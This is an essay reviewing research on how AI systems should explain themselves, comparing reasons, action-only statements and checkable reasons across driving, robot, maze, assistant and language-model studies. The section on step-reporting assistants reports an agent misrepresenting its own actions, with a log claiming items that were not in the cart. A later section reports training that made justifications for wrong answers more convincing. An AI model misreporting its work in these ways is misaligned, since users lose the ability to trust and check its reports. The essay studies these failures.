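People continued to argue for giving reasons after the era of expert systems, and later experiments could test the argument on questions with a known right answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), online workers looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. Some workers had no help, some saw a simulated AI system's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. The group that saw only the recommendation, 19 of the 102 workers, is close to an answer-only condition.

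Workers who saw explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those with no help. They also trusted the system more (3.56 against 3.17 on a five-point scale) and found it more helpful. On these figures, giving reasons improved both decisions and attitudes, as its defenders had predicted.

The six-point gain is less certain than the reported p-value of .02 suggests, because the statistical test seems to have treated the 2,016 answers from these two groups as independent. The answers came from 84 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and again found significant differences.

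Each worker who saw explanations saw two forms, a list of the ingredients the system had recognised and a set of four photographs of plates it had classed as similar. The questions were yes-or-no, and workers accepted correct recommendations about equally often with the lists (81%) and the photographs (78%). However, they accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations with the lists, compared with 37% with the photographs. They nevertheless trusted the system more when it showed the lists, and most of them preferred it that way.

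Workers could spot a mistake by comparing the photographs, as when the system took churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A list of ingredients can also contain an obvious mistake, but the reader has to compare words with a photograph and then work out what the ingredients imply about fat. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that workers avoided this effort by going along with the recommendation. The lists are closer than the photographs to a justified explanation in words, so the result is a reason for caution about the form of explanation that the expert-system researchers had favoured.

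Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often workers without explanations rejected wrong recommendations, and the rate can't be worked out from the overall scores. The system was apparently right on three plates in four. A group that answered correctly on 80% of the plates where the system was right and 32% of those where it was wrong would average 68%, but so would a group that scored 64% and 80%. Explanations helped workers catch errors if the group without them fit the first pattern, but made workers worse at it if that group fit the second. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75%, slightly better than the workers who saw reasons.

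### The explanation effect

The main criticism of this research is that it counted agreement as success. Gönül and colleagues are unusually open about this. They note that almost nobody had studied whether explanations help people accept advice wisely, and then measure how far people accept it. Their 116 business students saw graphs of past data with a system's forecasts, and could adjust those forecasts before submitting their own. The researchers took smaller adjustments to mean that an explanation was more persuasive. Long and confidently worded explanations were the most effective at getting students to accept the system's forecast ranges. A longer explanation may contain more information, but a confident tone doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

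Such results may be due to an effect psychologists had already found. People who explain why something might be true tend to think it more likely afterwards, even if they have learned nothing new about it. Research in the 1990s, including a 1995 article by Swinney, connected this "explanation effect" with the explanation facilities of expert systems. A plausible mechanism is that an auditor who follows an argument that a company has set aside too little has to imagine that this is true, and while doing so pays less attention to how it might be false. If so, a justification will raise her belief in a false conclusion as well as a true one.

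Newer work gives the critics some support. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people trusted a system more with explanations than without, whether the explanations were pictures, rules or ordinary language. But they did not consistently find the system more understandable or predictable, although MYCIN's builders had expected people to trust a system because they understood it.

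### How defenders of reasons reply

Defenders can answer, first, that acceptance was the right thing to measure at the time, because people kept rejecting good advice. Gönül and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students ignored a forecasting or planning system even when they could see that it was doing better than they were, and even when they were paid for their results. Pushing such reluctant users towards acceptance can help, though less so as people become more willing to accept a machine's advice.

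A good reason ought to persuade. An auditor who learns that the company collects only 60% of its oldest bills has evidence that the sum set aside for unpaid bills is too small, and she should now think this more likely. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as a goal of explanation only when it follows from understanding how the AI system works and what mistakes it can make. Honest explanation and empty persuasion would both increase agreement, so Ye and Johnson's finding about attitudes is compatible with either.

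Explanations do not always increase trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, people who got full explanations trusted the system less than people who got none. Shorter explanations of why the agent did one thing rather than another produced higher trust. The paper tentatively attributes the drop to explanations that were too long or complicated. This result is evidence against the idea that any explanation will win people over, but it does little to support giving reasons, because the full explanations lowered people's trust in a trustworthy system. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), which covers 217 studies, also found that user studies had reached diverging conclusions.

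The defenders' remaining argument is that a person harmed by a decision needs to know the grounds for it in order to contest it, whether or not giving reasons improves the decision itself. Someone who learns only that a bank has refused her a loan can complain, but not about anything specific. If she learns that the bank refused because her income was below its minimum, she can send in a payslip that shows otherwise, or argue that the minimum is unfair. Even if most refusals are correct, she needs the reason to tell whether hers is a mistake.

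The EU has written part of this argument into law. Article 86 of its AI Act entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if they consider themselves harmed by it. The right covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties on such systems until 2 December 2027, *The National Law Review* reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the delay may not apply to it.

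The person with this right is often not the end user. A loan officer uses the system, while the applicant may never see it. The officer needs a reason before the decision, to judge whether to follow the recommendation, and the applicant needs one afterwards, to dispute it. A reason that makes the officer too ready to agree could still help the applicant, so a bank might sensibly show the officer less than it later tells the applicant. But the reason helps the applicant only if the decision was based on it. If the bank cites her income when the system marked her down for her address, she can prove the income figure wrong and be refused again.

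## The case for stating only the action

An explanation that states only the action makes no claim about what went on inside the system, so it can't mislead users about that. A bank that gives no reason for refusing a loan, for example, at least doesn't lead the applicant to dispute the wrong reason. Such explanations are also short, and users can often check them against what the system visibly does.

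### Why a bare statement might be enough

A passenger in a self-driving car who hears "Turning left" knows within seconds whether the car turned left. To check the reason in "Turning left because it's quicker", she would need to know the traffic on both roads. Even if left is quicker, the car may have turned for some other reason.

Without being prompted, people compare what a machine says with what it does. Some of the workers who watched the robots among the boulders were reassured when a robot's words matched its moves, and a driver interviewed for *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) used the same kind of match to judge whether a car was safe. The study interviewed 17 American drivers after they watched three short videos of a self-driving car. Five heard only actions ("Rerouting"), five heard only reasons ("Severe accident ahead"), five heard both, and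 two heard no explanation.

Two of the five who heard only actions liked how short and clear the messages were, but four of the five said that the missing reasons made them put in more mental effort, because they kept trying to work out why the car was doing what it did.

Reasons alone also left people unsure what the car would do. Two of the drivers who heard only reasons pointed out that the same reason can lead to different actions, since a car that detects an accident ahead might slow down, stop or take another road. This supports always stating the action, but not leaving out the reason. The five who heard both were the most positive, although three people said that so much information could be overwhelming in heavy city traffic. With groups this small, the interviews are better evidence of what people may find difficult than of which message works best.

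For simple outputs, people may not want a reason. Schott, Hienert and Papenmeier (2024), in *What Did I Say Again?*, describe a study by Juneja and colleagues of people with no expertise in AI or search technology. They didn't need an explanation when a search engine gave a single, unambiguous answer such as a date, but they found short explanations useful for complicated searches, such as looking for a product to buy.

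Even a robot's route across a map seems complicated enough for people to want reasons. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) showed 100 online participants routes on a grid and asked them to rate different explanations. Participants said they understood "We move east at grid 10" less well than the same sentence with a reason. Their trust that the explanation was correct rose clearly when the reason was that the move led to the shortest route, but hardly at all when it was that the move led to the most flexible future route. This may be because participants could compare distances by counting squares, whereas it is much harder to see which move leaves more options open. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that flexibility is less directly connected to reaching the destination.

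### "Car is braking"

If brevity is the main attraction of action-only messages, they should do best when people have no time to think. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested this with 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford University. The students drove a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and highway. They controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically when a hazard such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared.

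A quarter of the students heard "Car is braking" just before the car braked. Others heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", or the action and the reason together, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The rest heard no message.

Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, straying over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Among students who weren't told the action, hearing the reason made no difference to how often they strayed.

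Koo and colleagues suggest two reasons why a message about braking affected steering. "Car is braking" may have made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. It may also have left them wondering why the car was braking when they needed to be watching the road. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure whom the students held responsible or what they were thinking about. The 2025 interviews give the first some support, because some drivers who heard only actions couldn't tell whether they were only being informed or needed to act.

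The result is less secure than the large gap suggests. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only straying over the road edge differed between the messages. Their test of whether the effect of the reason depended on hearing the action gives a p-value of about .011. If the messages had no effect, at least one of six unrelated measures would still give a result this strong about 6% of the time. The direct gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is harder to attribute to chance, but an independent repetition would be more informative than further analysis of these 64 students.

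Students who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely but felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Those who heard only the reason felt best. Students also rated the car more highly on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability when its messages included a reason. Koo and colleagues conclude that a car should give both the action and the reason when safety is critical and that the reason alone may be best otherwise, so they don't recommend the action alone in either case.

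This is a serious problem for the argument from attention. "Obstacle ahead" takes about as long to hear as "Car is braking", so a designer who wants a short message can still give the reason. The reason was also probably more useful than the action, because the students could hear and feel the car braking but might not have noticed the jaywalker.

However, the experiment used an unusually favourable kind of reason. "Obstacle ahead" describes something on the road that a driver can check by looking, and doesn't explain how the software reached its decision. It also helps her drive, since she may need to steer round the obstacle. A passenger has less use for the information, and a reason like "because this route is quicker" can't be checked at a glance. The alerts also came when there was a real hazard, so the study didn't test which message would help a driver notice that the car was braking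 for no good reason.

*What and When to Explain?*, a later study, used mixed reality in real vehicles to show passengers what the car was detecting. The displays improved trust, feelings of safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental burden, "even without explaining the underlying causes". This is limited support for leaving reasons out, because the line between a reason and a plain report is blurred here too. A display that picks out a pedestrian gives much the same information as "Obstacle ahead", which Koo and colleagues counted as a reason.

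### Learning from a car that explains itself

Explanations from a driving coach have to meet different demands, because people need to remember what the coach tells them. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load*, had 41 people with ordinary driving licences learn to drive on a simulated racetrack. Between their own attempts, participants sat in the simulator while an AI system drove four laps. Three of the four groups received explanations during two of those laps.

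Each action was a place to position the car, such as the left edge of the track. Each reason was the advantage of that position, for example that moving left widens the arc of the next turn and preserves momentum. One group heard both, while another heard only the reasons and saw the best path, the racing line, projected onto the track.

| What the coach provided | Distance from the racing line | Speed |
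|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Slightly worse than before | Improved |
| Spoken actions | Improved significantly more than with no explanation | Top speed rose by 9 mph less than with no explanation |
| Spoken actions and spoken reasons | Improved, but not significantly more than with no explanation | No significant difference from no explanation |
| Projected line and spoken reasons | Improved significantly more than with no explanation | No significant difference from no explanation |

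As its defenders would expect, action-only coaching taught people where to put the car, but they gained less speed than people who got no explanation. Kaufman and colleagues think these learners concentrated on position because they heard about nothing else. Learners in this group also wanted to know why the car moved as it did, and one said they couldn't generalise without knowing this.

In interviews, learners who heard both the instructions and the reasons said they felt overwhelmed, and their position on the track didn't improve reliably. Learners who saw the line and heard the reasons didn't complain of this. This suggests the problem was delivering everything through speech, since "move to the left edge" also leaves a learner to work out exactly where to aim. The measured differences in mental load were consistent with this explanation but not statistically significant.

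The reasons covered subjects that the actions didn't, such as how to gain speed, though a coach could have stated actions about speed too. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The groups were also small, with ten or eleven people each, and their trust in the coach didn't differ detectably. Even so, the study makes the argument from attention more precise. People can take in a reason while watching a fast, unfamiliar task if the action is presented visually.

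### When people can already see why

The participants in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* had time to read. They read about three situations each for a search-and-rescue drone and a robot making pancakes. Every description included what the system did next. In one, the robot had no mixer, so it mixed the ingredients by hand.

One group read only what the system had done. The paper calls it the group without explanations, but it is effectively an action-only group. Another group also got a full explanation, which for the mixing was that the robot wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. A third group got a contrastive explanation, which gives only the reasons that help explain why the system did one thing instead of another. For the mixing, the only such reason was that the robot had no mixer.

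The analysis covers the 104 people who passed the attention checks and gave consistent answers about trust. Their median trust on a five-point scale was as follows.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Action and full explanation | about 3.1 | about 3.1 |
| Action and contrastive explanation | 3.5 | 3.67 |

People who got full explanations trusted the systems less than people told only the action, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but not significantly more than the action alone. The clearest result in favour of action-only messages is that, in two of the six situations, people who got full explanations were significantly less likely than people told only the action to think the system had done what it should. The paper treats the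 systems as trustworthy, so this was a loss of justified confidence.

The paper's conjecture that length or complexity caused the drops only partly fits its materials. The full explanations in the two situations with significant drops had four parts each, while the drone's other two explanations had six or seven parts and no significant drop. Length may still matter, but something about the content must matter too.

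One possibility is that the reasons told people what they already knew. Participants had just read that the robot had no mixer, so anyone could see why it was mixing by hand. The paper mentions that Kaptein and colleagues suspected the same cause when explanations in their earlier study made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Another possibility is that some reasons sounded odd. When the drone left to recharge, the full explanation included the fact that it had received no new requests, although participants had just read that it had accepted one.

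People's preferences were also a poor guide to which explanations worked. When all participants compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred contrastive explanations in two situations and full ones in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. The two situations in which they preferred full explanations were the same two in which full explanations had reduced belief that the system acted correctly. A developer who chose the format by asking users would therefore have picked the less effective one in those cases. Similarly, the students in the Stanford simulator felt worst with the message that went with the safest driving.

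### Assistants that report their steps

An AI assistant that does a task on a computer, such as ordering food through a website, usually reports its steps as it works. These reports are the closest everyday equivalent of "I will stand still".

Statements of action alone can be much better than silence. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people use a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car. One version worked silently and gave a full answer at the end. The other reported its planned steps and results along the way, such as finding a contact or adding a charging stop. The reports made the assistant seem much faster (effect size 1.01), improved the experience (0.54) and raised trust (0.38). They also slightly reduced how much effort the task seemed to take. In interviews, participants said they would want detailed reports at first, fewer once the assistant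 had proved reliable, and detailed ones again for new or high-stakes requests.

The contrast with "Car is braking" makes sense because a driver can feel a car braking, whereas someone waiting for an assistant to search her contacts has no other sign that anything is happening. But this is a problem for the argument that users can check an action statement. The statement is easiest to check when users can already see the action, and then it adds little. It adds much more when the action is hidden, but users then have to take it on trust.

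People can often see an assistant's actions on the computer screen, but they may not look. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who hadn't switched on previews of the assistant's actions didn't notice that it had put four croissants in the shopping cart. A message stating only the action would probably have been enough to alert them. Other participants could see both the web page and the assistant's messages but struggled to follow the two at once.

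A step report that states only the action avoids errors about the system's inner workings, but it can still be wrong about the action. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an assistant called Magentic-UI. One participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected complaints from Reddit, lists misrepresentation of the agent's own actions among the failures that users report.

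None of these studies compares steps alone with the same steps plus reasons, and that comparison appears to be missing from research on computer-using assistants. Magentic-UI's reports mix steps with the reasons for them, so its users' mistakes aren't evidence for or against either form. Most of the evidence that separates the two comes from research on cars and robots.

### When the stated action is the mistake

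Critics of action-only messages can accept all this and still object that users need to know when the system is making a mistake. "I will stand still" shows that something is happening, but the message is the same whether standing still is right or wrong. It may even make the problem worse, since some workers in the three-robot experiment took short, plain phrases as a sign of competence.

In one task, Magentic-UI's users had to find out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. A message that gave only the amount saved would not have shown whether the assistant had used the right prices or counted the two-year-old correctly.

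Defenders can reply that reasons may not reveal the mistake either. A sensible account of how a task was approached can reassure people even when the details are wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying the assistant had followed a "reasonable" process. In a second study, with twelve participants, the researchers compared three summaries of the assistant's work. Participants found errors least often with the flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the overall process.

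A better reply is that the action statement should be more specific. If toddlers get in free, a parent who knows this would spot the mistake in "I added the price of four tickets" without being told why the assistant did it. Schott and colleagues built a shopping assistant that makes similarly specific statements. It might quote a customer's request for a "rather small" laptop and then state that it had searched for screens of 15 inches or less. A customer who had 12 inches in mind can see at once that the assistant misunderstood. In their study of 135 people, these statements and the highlighting of relevant product details together made the assistant seem more transparent.

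Some evidence suggests that this kind of detail helps people find errors, but it is mixed. The most successful of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three summaries set out what the task required. The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the assistant's assumptions, and tested it with another twelve people. Participants found errors faster, but their final judgments were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the assistant was right.

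Specific statements also leave checking to the user, who may not realise that she has stopped doing it. Twelve people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe times when they had paid too little attention to an AI system's work, but often they hadn't noticed at the time.

How well a reply that states only the action works depends on what the user knows. Someone who wanted one croissant can tell from "I have added four croissants" that the order is wrong, without being given a reason. Someone who asks whether annual passes are worth buying usually doesn't know the answer, so she has nothing to compare the assistant's conclusion with, however precisely the assistant states it.

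## The case for reasons that users can check

Suppose an assistant tells a parent that annual passes to the aquarium will save her family money because families who go often usually spend less with passes. The reason is sensible, but it doesn't help her tell whether her own family would save money. If the assistant instead lists the ticket prices, who needs a ticket and what the passes cost, she can check the prices on the aquarium's website and redo the sum in a few minutes.

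People who hold the third position would give her the prices and leave out the remark about families. They think a reason helps someone decide whether to accept an output only if it helps them check whether the output is correct. A reason's verifiability is the degree to which it lets a reader do that check.

### A route drawn on a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* illustrates the argument with an AI system that answers whether there is a route through a maze. If the system only answers yes, a user has to believe it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. The paper compares this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution probably takes exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

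A reason that users can check can make even a poor system useful. For example, someone who solves 80% of problems alone might work with a system that is right only 10% of the time, but whose reasons always let her recognise its right answers. She accepts those and solves the rest herself, so she can expect to get 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

In medicine, by contrast, a system might predict that a scan shows lung cancer and cite the irregular edge of a spot in the left lung as the reason. The patient can't judge whether the edge is irregular or whether that matters, so she has to trust the reason as well as the prediction. A radiologist can look at the edge, but it is only one of several signs and doesn't settle the diagnosis.

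Reasons can sometimes reveal an obvious fault. If the system points to a mark outside the lung, the radiologist knows something has gone wrong. But *In Search of Verifiability* argues that this rarely helps, because systems often make bad predictions for credible reasons, and a prediction can be right even when the reason for it is wrong. A radiologist who spots a bad reason therefore still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

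Most reasons fall between the maze and the scan. Even a drawn route gives only a partial check, because if it crosses a wall, another route may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit helps little, and the paper conjectures that users would need to see the shortest routes to all three. Similarly, the parent needs the prices of both single tickets and passes.

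The paper supports its argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, it counts the explanations as verifiable, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 others, it finds neither verifiable explanations nor better joint performance. In the remaining three, people and systems did better together, but they also did so when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

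This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper classified the explanations after the results were known. For example, two of the experiments gave people written reasons to help them answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. The paper counts the reasons as verifiable only in the experiment where they were interactive, which was also the one that succeeded. That may be correct, but someone who didn't know the results might have classified them differently. Still, four of the five successes used reasons in words, so the argument isn't only about pictures.

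### Weighing the effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with mazes. They treat overreliance as the result of a choice, though not always a conscious one. A user can accept the system's answer, which takes no effort but risks an error, or make the effort to check it or do the task herself. She will make that effort if the benefit of being right seems worth it.

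Suppose the system is wrong one time in five and each correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents a maze. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and few people would trace a route for that.

This could explain why so many experiments have found that explanations don't reduce overreliance. In the experiment with plates of food, for example, the ingredient lists took about as much effort to use as the photograph. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

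Across five studies, 731 online participants worked with a simulated AI system that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. The system was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the route it gave went through a wall.

The first study varied the size of the mazes. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on small ones (10 by 10). Drawing the route made no detectable difference on either size. On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

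In the second study, the system gave the same routes in words, such as "left, up, right". On medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with written routes than with drawn ones. At every size, the written routes did no better than the suggestion alone. The words contained all the information users needed, but users had to apply each instruction to the maze themselves. This suggests that explanations in plain language can be hard to check, though some, such as the robot's message about the boulders, are much easier.

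A small third study made the system's errors obvious. Fifteen people saw the drawn route turn blue once it had gone through a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong suggestions. There were only about 45 of these, though. An AI system also usually can't identify its own mistakes, and software that can tell when a route crosses a wall could withhold the answer instead.

In the fourth study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. This is the best evidence that people choose how carefully to check. Clearer explanations might reduce overreliance just by making errors more visible, but a larger reward doesn't change what people can see.

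Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much of a 100-credit reward people would give up to see an explanation as well as a suggestion. People would give up about 17 more credits for drawn routes on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for drawn routes than for written ones. On medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents. Unlike participants in the Stanford driving simulator, these people preferred the form of explanation that also helped them.

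Mazes suit this theory unusually well because they have definite answers, some participants enjoyed them, and every wrong route visibly went through a wall. But a chatbot can give a fluent, orderly argument for a wrong answer, and a reader may not find a fault as obvious as that.

### Measuring whether reasons expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, devised a measure of how well a language model's reasons help people judge its answers. It works as follows:

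1. A rater sees a question and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer is correct.
2. The same rater, or a different one, judges the answer with the model's justification beside it.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was right.
4. They work out the share of correct second judgments in each group, and average the four shares with equal weight.

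The invented example with 70 right and 30 wrong outputs shows what this adds. The people who saw no reasons supply the first judgments, and the people who saw reasons supply the second. The second group's 69 correct judgments might divide up like this:

| Output | First judgment | Number of outputs | Correct second judgments | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted (correct) | 49 | 47 | 0.96 |
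| Right | Rejected (incorrect) | 21 | 16 | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Accepted (incorrect) | 15 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Wrong | Rejected (correct) | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

Overall accuracy is 69%, but the four shares average only 0.53. A reader who accepts every output is correct about all the right ones and none of the wrong ones, so her four shares are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Her shares would be the same if the system were right 99% of the time.

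Someone who ignores the reasons and repeats her first judgments also scores 0.5, however good those judgments were, because she is right in two groups and wrong in the other two. To score higher, she has to correct a larger share of her wrong first judgments than the share of her right ones that she changes to wrong. This holds only if the same person makes both judgments, because a more capable second rater could score well above 0.5 without any help from the reasons.

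Zhu and colleagues tested the approach with 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers they saw alone and 80.9% of those they saw with justifications. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is four judgments out of 152. The justifications don't seem to have helped much, though such a small difference is no evidence that they did harm. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part and could apparently judge most of the answers without help.

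Most of the study's judgments came from three AI raters. On answers with justifications, their agreement with the students was about halfway between chance and perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.501). When the AI raters judged quickly, their accuracy rose from 55% without justifications to 85% with them. But Zhu and colleagues chose the forty answers so that quick AI judgments without justifications would be wrong about half the time. Some of the rise probably comes from that choice, and people may not see the same gain.

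### More accurate models and rewritten reasons

Zhu and colleagues compared seven language models on five sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. The most accurate models tended to have the least verifiable justifications, mainly because raters found their wrong answers harder to detect. A small model, OLMo2-7B, often scored highest for verifiability.

One stage of training, which adjusts a model towards whichever of two responses people prefer, had a similar effect within a single model, Tulu3.1-8B. Before this stage, raters who saw justifications for the model's answers to a set of school arithmetic problems caught 72% of the wrong answers that had passed the first judgment. Afterwards they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

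Another possible explanation is that the remaining errors are harder to find. An accurate model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, and readers may struggle to spot those mistakes however the model words its reasons. Sorting answers by the rater's first judgment only roughly controls for difficulty, since two answers that both fool a rater at first can differ greatly in how hard they are to judge.

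The researchers then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more professional wording and simpler language all lowered the scores on school arithmetic, by up to 0.08, and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere. Easier explanations helped in the maze studies, where a drawn route made errors easier to see, but simpler wording may only make an error easier to miss. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain didn't help much either, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

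Two methods did help. For mathematics, a model compared each justification with other answers to the same question and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08, from starting points of 0.73 to 0.78. The method didn't work reliably for factual questions, so for those a stronger model checked each claim and marked in the text any that were false or that it couldn't verify. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

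Both methods added information that the original justification lacked, which fits the argument for verifiability. But a note marking a claim as false is another AI system's opinion, and a reader who can't check the claim has to trust the note instead. AI raters produced these scores too, so it is still unknown whether the rewritten justifications would help people.

### Explaining why the system is unsure

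Users with little time to check might do better if the system told them where it was uncertain. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 online participants, who each judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. The system called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

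One group saw only a restatement of the verdict, such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty", which is close to an action-only explanation. Another group saw reasons for the verdict. A third saw an explanation of the uncertainty, covering where the documents and the claim agreed or conflicted and how this affected the system's certainty.

| | Verdict restated | Reasons for the verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
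|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts (p = .164). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study and adds a separate test for wrong verdicts, which also found no significant difference (p = .307). Warren and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a real difference of a few points. Even if the observed differences are real, the explanation of uncertainty mostly made people more cautious. People who saw it used fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw reasons for the verdict, but also fewer right ones.

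Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing, and one example shows why. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system had found a document that quoted the claim to debunk it, and the explanation gave the matching words as a reason to doubt that the claim was false. This may accurately describe what made the system unsure, but it doesn't help a reader work out whether windmills repay the energy used to build them. The reasons for the verdict included the document's statement that a windmill on a good site could repay that energy in three years or less, which a participant could look up.

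Access to the documents probably also helped keep the groups' judgments similar in quality. Among people who saw only the restated verdict, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for it and 55% of those who saw explanations of uncertainty. People with explanations read less and judged about as well, which is a benefit if effort matters. The risk is that they will also read less when an explanation quotes a document selectively. Warren and colleagues' participants seemed fairly alert to selective quoting, but according to the reprinted study, people might miss it in longer documents.

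### Do people check answers in real conversations?

Participants in these experiments were paid to judge an AI system's answers, whereas most chatbot users just want to get something done. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers collect. In 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

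So people do question chatbots without a researcher asking them to, but it is harder to say how well they do it. The records don't show whether the chatbots' answers were right, so users may have questioned good answers as often as bad ones. Users who replied "Are you sure?" were relying on the same system to check itself, and those who carried on may have looked the answer up elsewhere. Biswas and Lin used an AI model to classify the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the replies the model labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

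Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned 70% or more of the answers. This much questioning was more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

The answers gave users little to check. Nearly a third (31.9%) invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. That is a ratio of 24 to 1, or about 16 to 1 after correcting for errors in the software that detected appeals to authority. The saved records may also lack some links that users saw at the time. Even so, a phrase like "experts recommend" gives a user nothing to open or compare. Users seem to have done little extra checking when an answer expressed doubt. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried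 on was only about 10% higher after an answer that sounded uncertain.

### When users lack the time or skill to check

One objection to the third position is that checking takes time and knowledge that many users don't have. A parent who has to look up every price might as well do the whole calculation herself. *In Search of Verifiability* accepts that a user can check a reason only if she knows enough about the task. Even to check a route through the maze, she has to know what counts as a valid route.

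The paper draws on research into how groups solve problems. A member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise a correct solution and the member has the time, ability and motivation to demonstrate it. A patient looking at a lung scan doesn't know enough, however much the system explains. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants also lacked the knowledge they needed. The researchers had removed source names from the documents, and some people treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was credible.

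Time is the easier problem to solve, because designers can make checking quicker. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study they cite, participants had to follow links and clicked at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Placement may explain only part of the gap, because the tasks differed and Warren and colleagues gave participants up to five minutes for each claim. Users also don't have to check everything. If people weigh effort against benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, the parent can ignore a doubtful restaurant tip and still check the sum before she buys the passes.

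A quicker check doesn't help a patient who wouldn't know what to look for. For her, *In Search of Verifiability* suggests a different standard of appropriate reliance, which is to follow whoever is more likely to be right. If she is right 60% of the time on some task and the system 99.999% of the time, she should accept its answer even though it will occasionally be wrong. To apply this standard, she needs to know how often the system has been right about scans like hers, which she can't learn from a remark about the edge of a spot.

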